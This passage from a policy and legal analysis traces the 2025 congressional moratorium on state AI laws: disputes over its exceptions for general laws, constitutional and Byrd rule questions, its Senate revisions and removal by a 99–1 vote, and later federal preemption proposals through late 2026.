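Haykel chose the 16 laws as case studies, so the ratings do not show what share of all state AI laws would have been blocked. ARI also opposed the moratorium, as Tech Policy Press' *The State AI Laws Likeliest to Be Blocked by a Moratorium* noted, but the ratings do not look inflated. Haykel rated only six of the 16 laws "likely", and the paper accepts that federal preemption could in principle lower costs for small companies. All six regulate AI expressly. Most of the uncertain ones regulate something else that now depends on AI, such as a feed, a profile or a political advertisement.

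The larger figure comes from Public Citizen, whose analysis found that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws on automation, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Public Citizen called its list preliminary and incomplete, and compiled it for the Senate version, which had no criminal exception. The list therefore includes bans on deepfake pornography, though states could have kept enforcing the criminal ones under the House-passed text.

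Any such total also depends on how the exceptions are read. If a law had to meet every listed condition to be exempt, 200 is far too low, because each state's general laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination would also have been at risk. If meeting one condition was enough, as one reading of the committee text allowed, a law could survive by charging no fee, and the total would be close to zero. A figure in the hundreds makes sense only on a reading between these two, and it still depends on whether a privacy statute with one clause on profiling counts as a blocked law. The Center for American Progress (2025) gave no number, saying instead that the moratorium would have blocked "most AI laws" wherever it applied.

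### Whether general laws were safe

On 16 May 2025 a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general wrote to House leaders to oppose the moratorium, calling it "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy". They had a direct interest in its scope because they enforce their states' consumer protection laws.

Representative Obernolte called their concern about consumer protection "spurious" in Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesnt Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025), saying that laws that did not target AI were exempt. At the hearing on 21 May he told doubters to "read the freaking bill", according to the official transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives. He held the same view in February 2026, when he called the moratorium "very misunderstood" in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

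People who had studied the text supported Obernolte's reading. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* concluded that the committee text seemed designed to leave alone technology-neutral laws, including those on civil rights and privacy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, wrote in Hendrix's collection that the moratorium posed a simple test of whether a law singles out AI. Thierer, of R Street, listed civil rights law, product defect law and the common law among the remedies states would keep.

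But the exception for general laws was more complicated than the test that Obernolte and Chilson described, because it included a condition about comparable systems and was part of a list joined by "and". Thierer said that states could pass new technology-neutral rules as long as these did not interfere with "interstate algorithmic commerce", a phrase that does not appear in the moratorium. This suggests that even a leading supporter thought states could not pass some neutral laws, so the attorneys general had reason to worry.

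Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that privacy and tort law "regulate" AI without singling it out, just as a speed limit regulates trucks. Those laws would therefore have needed an exception, and they might not have qualified for one because of the "and". Venzke added that courts would follow the plain meaning of the text, not what its supporters said at a hearing.

Amba Kak, codirector of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, made a more cautious version of this argument. She told The Markup that it was reasonable to think California could keep enforcing its privacy law, but risky to count on courts agreeing when the rest of the moratorium was so sweeping. Her caution is well founded, because a company with a lot of money at stake could have contested the middle reading, and a state would have had to pay for the litigation.

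Bullock's December 2025 analysis shows that better drafting of the list would not have ended the dispute, because "generally applicable" would still have had no settled meaning. It is unclear whether the term covers laws that respond to AI without mentioning it, such as the ELVIS Act, or old laws that happen to burden AI more than other technology. Strict liability for defective products could become an example of the second kind if AI systems turned out to fail in ways that ordinary software does not. Bullock's institute looked for court decisions that would settle such questions and found none that helped much. He expected courts to disagree and thought a clear answer might take years. States could have been well into the ten-year moratorium before they knew which of their laws it covered.

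Even if general laws had survived the moratorium, they would not have done everything that the AI-specific laws did. Karr noted that people had used older consumer protection, privacy and tort law against AI companies with some success, but these laws mostly provide a remedy after someone has been harmed. At the May hearing, Kak argued that general rules had not stopped companies from offering chatbots that build emotional dependence in children, and called for specific limits on such products.

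### Whether Congress could bar enforcement without rules of its own

The moratorium would have displaced state law without creating a federal regulator or federal standards for AI. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that this raised a problem under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has derived a rule against "commandeering" from that principle, under which Congress may not order states to make laws or carry out federal programs.

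*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is the most helpful case for the states. Congress had forbidden most states to authorize sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Court struck down the federal ban because ordering a legislature not to pass a law is as much a command as ordering it to pass one. Hung contends that the moratorium would have had a similar effect in practice, since it would have shut states out of fields such as consumer protection and civil rights and offered nothing in return.

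The reply begins with Hung's concession that the moratorium did not require any state to pass a law or run a program. Preemption ordinarily displaces state law rather than commanding states, and *Murphy* preserved that distinction. Under *Murphy*, a preemption provision is valid if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private parties rather than states. The Court decided whom a provision regulates by its substance rather than its wording. Like the moratorium, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is worded as a ban on states enforcing certain laws, in its case laws on airline prices, routes and services, but its effect is to give airlines a right to make those choices themselves.

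One can describe the moratorium as a ten-year right for companies to develop and sell AI without special state rules. Congress's power over interstate commerce covers products sold across the country, and the Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law. The lack of federal AI rules does not defeat this argument, because Congress may decide that a market should have fewer rules. Federal laws on fraud and discrimination would still have applied to AI companies.

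Hung's other arguments are less persuasive. He writes that section 43201(c) left its terms undefined, but subsection (d) defined them. Hung also relies on the presumption that Congress does not mean to displace traditional state powers, which the Court applied in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court declined to use that presumption where a statute expressly preempts state law, as the moratorium did. Hung is right that the Court has never directly decided whether Congress can suspend state authority over a new field without regulating it. Still, a challenge to the whole moratorium would probably have failed.

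A challenge to the moratorium's effect on laws governing states' own use of AI would have had a better chance. Stopping New Hampshire from enforcing its limits on surveillance by its own agencies would give private companies no new rights, because a vendor has no right to a state contract. Congress would be interfering in how a state directs its officials, which is hard to describe as regulating private parties.

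The Court avoided such a result in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), which concerned a federal law that stopped states from preventing "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. Missouri had barred its cities from offering them, and the Court let the state law stand because Congress had not clearly said it meant to interfere with a state's control of its local governments. A judge could have read the moratorium the same way and, without deciding the constitutional question, left states free to control their own agencies.

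## How the Senate rewrote and removed it, and what later proposals kept

On 5 June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, released its own version of the moratorium. The committee made it part of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to give states $42.45 billion for internet networks. The Senate text also added to BEAD the $500 million that the House had meant for the Department of Commerce's computers, and it let the program's grants pay for AI infrastructure.

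### From a ban to a funding condition

The Senate made the moratorium a grant condition because of the Byrd rule. The House had put its ban beside an appropriation that did not depend on it. A state's promise in return for a grant is easier to defend under the rule, because it can count as a term or condition of federal spending.

The June text added a funding condition but kept the moratorium as a separate requirement. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text in full. Subsection (p) withheld BEAD money from any state that did not comply with the moratorium, and a change to subsection (g) let the Department of Commerce "deobligate", or take back, grants from such a state. The moratorium itself, now subsection (q), still barred every "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. In BEAD that term means a state or territory,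 whether or not it accepts the new money. Roll Call (2025) reported that the committee had replaced the House's moratorium with a funding condition. The Center for American Progress more accurately described a standalone preemption measure much like the House's, and thought it unlikely to survive the Byrd rule.

The ban kept the House's wording on laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI and its reference to interstate commerce. It also kept the definitions and restored "software" and "application" to the definition of an AI system. The exceptions changed more and no longer included one for criminal law.

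The Senate text was more favorable to general laws. It kept the requirement that they treat AI in the same manner as comparable systems only for fees and bonds, and it gave "a body of common law" as an example of a generally applicable law. A negligence claim against a chatbot's maker would therefore have been safer. But the text still joined the conditions with "and", so it remained unclear whether a law had to meet all of them.

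### The parliamentarian's approval and the two problems left

The committee then revised the text again, calling the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tying it more closely to the new money. It also set aside $25 million for master services agreements (contracts that fix standard terms) for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision pass the parliamentarian's review, because parts of the section now had a small budget effect of their own. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) dates her approval to 21 June. She later asked the committee to clarify the language, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*.

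Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found two Byrd rule problems in the revised text. In their memo of 26 June 2025, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they wrote that the parliamentarian had apparently ruled on neither.

One argument was that the moratorium affected all $42.45 billion in BEAD, although the bill appropriated only $500 million. A threat to grants from 2021 is hard to describe as a condition on money appropriated in 2025.

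The other was that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. Subsection (q) said that states may not enforce certain laws, and nothing in the text made the loss of funds the only remedy. The Airline Deregulation Act has similar wording, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court let airlines use it to block state enforcement. An AI company that expected a state to sue could therefore have asked a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable, or waited to be sued and raised the moratorium as a defense. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws was a valid condition of a grant. They argued that giving outside companies a right to sue was different, because those companies had no part in the grant and might sue long after the state had received the money. Congress could have avoided this problem by making the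 loss of the new funds the only penalty.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

Cruz said that only the new money was at stake. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the provision an "optional $500 million state AI program". Senator Maria Cantwell replied that it contained a "backdoor" to the whole program.

Cantwell used Utah as her example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The state had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Dividing the new $500 million in the same proportions as the existing BEAD allocations would have given Utah a little under $4 million. Cantwell argued that the state could lose the $317 million even if it refused the new money, because the text made every state certify that it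 complied with the moratorium. The text also froze funds that a state had not yet passed on to the companies building its networks, and no state had passed on any.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) took a narrower view in *The AI Moratorium*. They read the freeze and the moratorium as covering only states that accepted money after the bill became law. But the power to take back grants applied to all "grant funds", no matter when the state had received them. They explained that a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. A state that declined the new money was safer, but if the department took back its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to accept the moratorium to get the money again.

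Even on this narrower reading, which follows the text more closely than Cantwell's, "optional" is misleading. A state could have refused the new money, but one that took it would have risked losing a grant many times larger, depending on how a court read "generally applicable". States might have had a constitutional defense under *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds to make them join a new program. Medicaid is a far larger part of state budgets than BEAD, though, so the precedent might not have protected them.

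Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the two senators still disagreed on 30 June, when the Senate was already voting on amendments.

### The Blackburn–Cruz amendment

By then the moratorium also lacked enough Republican support. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect child safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which covers imitations of a person's voice. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain kinds of law, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

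The amendment presented these as examples of generally applicable laws, but required such a law to be one that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, to "reasonably effectuate" the law's broader purposes. In an analysis published that evening, also titled *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that this requirement probably defeated the protections.

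Suppose Tennessee sued a company whose software clones singers' voices. Under the earlier text, the company would have argued that the ELVIS Act was not generally applicable. The amendment seemed to protect the act by naming laws on a person's voice, but the company could still have argued that the act falls almost entirely on AI companies, since few people clone voices by other means. If a court agreed that this burden was disproportionate, the act would have lost its exemption. Tennessee could have replied that the requirement about disproportionate burden applied only to the last item on the list, the common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely, because a comma separated the requirement from the whole list and because common law is the item least likely to single out AI.

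The Blackburn-Cruz amendment added examples to the existing exception, followed by a new requirement. A fraud or data protection law that had qualified under the earlier Senate text would now have had to pass a second test, on disproportionate burden, and the amendment did not say what the burden had to be disproportionate to. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the amendment simply added some examples, which is true of the list but not of the new requirement.

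Cantwell went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, saying that states and parents suing social media companies would have to prove that the law they relied on was not an undue burden. The wording she quoted does not specify who must prove what, though courts often expect the party that relies on an exception to show that it applies. Her claim that the amendment would end old bans on robocalls, including an Arkansas law of 1981, is weaker. A machine that only dials down a list makes no prediction or recommendation, so it does not fit the definitions, though software that chooses whom to call might.

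The amendment improved one part of the drafting. Arnold and Bullock noted that it rearranged the exceptions so that the limit on fees applied both to laws that help AI and to generally applicable laws. This change came close to writing the middle reading into the text and would have made it much harder to argue that a fraud statute also had to promote AI.

Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. Axios (2025) reported that opposition had centered on the burden requirement.

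### The 99–1 vote and the enacted law

Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment whose operative text was three words long: "Strike section 40012". 

Blackburn and Cantwell submitted the amendment to remove the section on 30 June, and the Senate adopted it the next day by 99 votes to 1, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and Thomas Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, according to MeriTalk. Cruz had formally proposed the five-year compromise that day but then withdrew it, so the section that senators removed still contained the ten-year moratorium.

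The vote also removed the $500 million, so no money went to BEAD or the Department of Commerce's computers from that provision. President Trump signed the act on 4 July. Its Commerce title ends at section 40011, and the official summary in govinfo's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) lists no AI program there.

The act funds a similar program at the Defense Department. Section 20006 provides $380 million to replace old business systems and deploy automation and AI so that the department can audit its accounts faster. Supporters of the moratorium had said such purchases needed protection from state AI laws, but Congress funded these without that protection.

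### What later proposals kept

House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025, but the bill passed in December without it. Later proposals differed more and more from the wording of section 43201.

| Proposal | State laws it targets | What it spares | Federal rules for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-passed text, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Laws that help AI, general laws, criminal provisions | None |
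| Blackburn–Cruz amendment, June 2025 | The same laws, for five years | Laws that help AI, and general laws that pass the burden test | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | "Onerous" AI laws, with no time limit | No fixed list for the order's own measures | None, but agencies must consider some |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on other subjects | Duties for the largest developers |
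| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | General laws, rules for users of AI, protections for minors, state procurement | Duties in the same areas |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the bill | Laws that protect people more | Duties, but no binding safety standards |

President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not define AI or a "State AI law" and has no exception for generally applicable laws. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to list the "onerous" ones.

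The order also tied broadband money to state AI laws again. States on the list would lose access to BEAD funds left over after network construction, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider whether to condition grants on a state's agreement not to enforce its AI laws while it received the money. This condition was the closest the order came to the moratorium, since it would suspend enforcement without repealing any law. The order could not displace state law by itself, and it asked White House advisers to draft legislation that would. That legislation was not to displace otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. It had been unclear how far section 43201 applied to those two subjects.

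The White House published its recommendations in March 2026 and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had meanwhile replaced its act with a narrower one based on notice to consumers, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

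In Congress, sponsors of preempting state laws began to offer federal rules in exchange. Senator Marsha Blackburn did so eight days after the order, when her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented a single national rulebook as the alternative to "AI amnesty". Her office's bill text includes limits on AI companions for minors and a federal program to evaluate advanced AI.

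Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, made a similar change. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that the draft would put duties on the largest frontier developers. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it would have preempted only state laws on AI development, for three years. Illinois's rule on how employers use AI would presumably have survived, because it governs the use of AI rather than its development.

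The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, was more specific. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes how it set federal standards for the most advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reports that it barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A law like California's SB 53, on catastrophic risks, falls within those areas, although the word "new" might have exempted SB 53 itself. City bans on rent-setting software would probably have stood, since they mainly restrict landlords.

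The FRONTIER Act kept the exception for generally applicable law, and the meaning of that term remained uncertain. The uncertainty mattered much less than it had under section 43201, whose very broad bar would have covered ordinary fraud and discrimination laws without the exception. The FRONTIER Act's bar would seldom have affected such laws anyway.

Trahan's revision of 19 November 2026 reversed the direction of preemption. It calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. This raises a new question of wording, because it is not always obvious which law protects people more. If federal law required an annual independent audit, for example, a state might require audits every six months but let the company's own staff do them.

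Two other frontier AI proposals had appeared by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted on 4 December that neither these proposals nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. None of the three had become law, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking.
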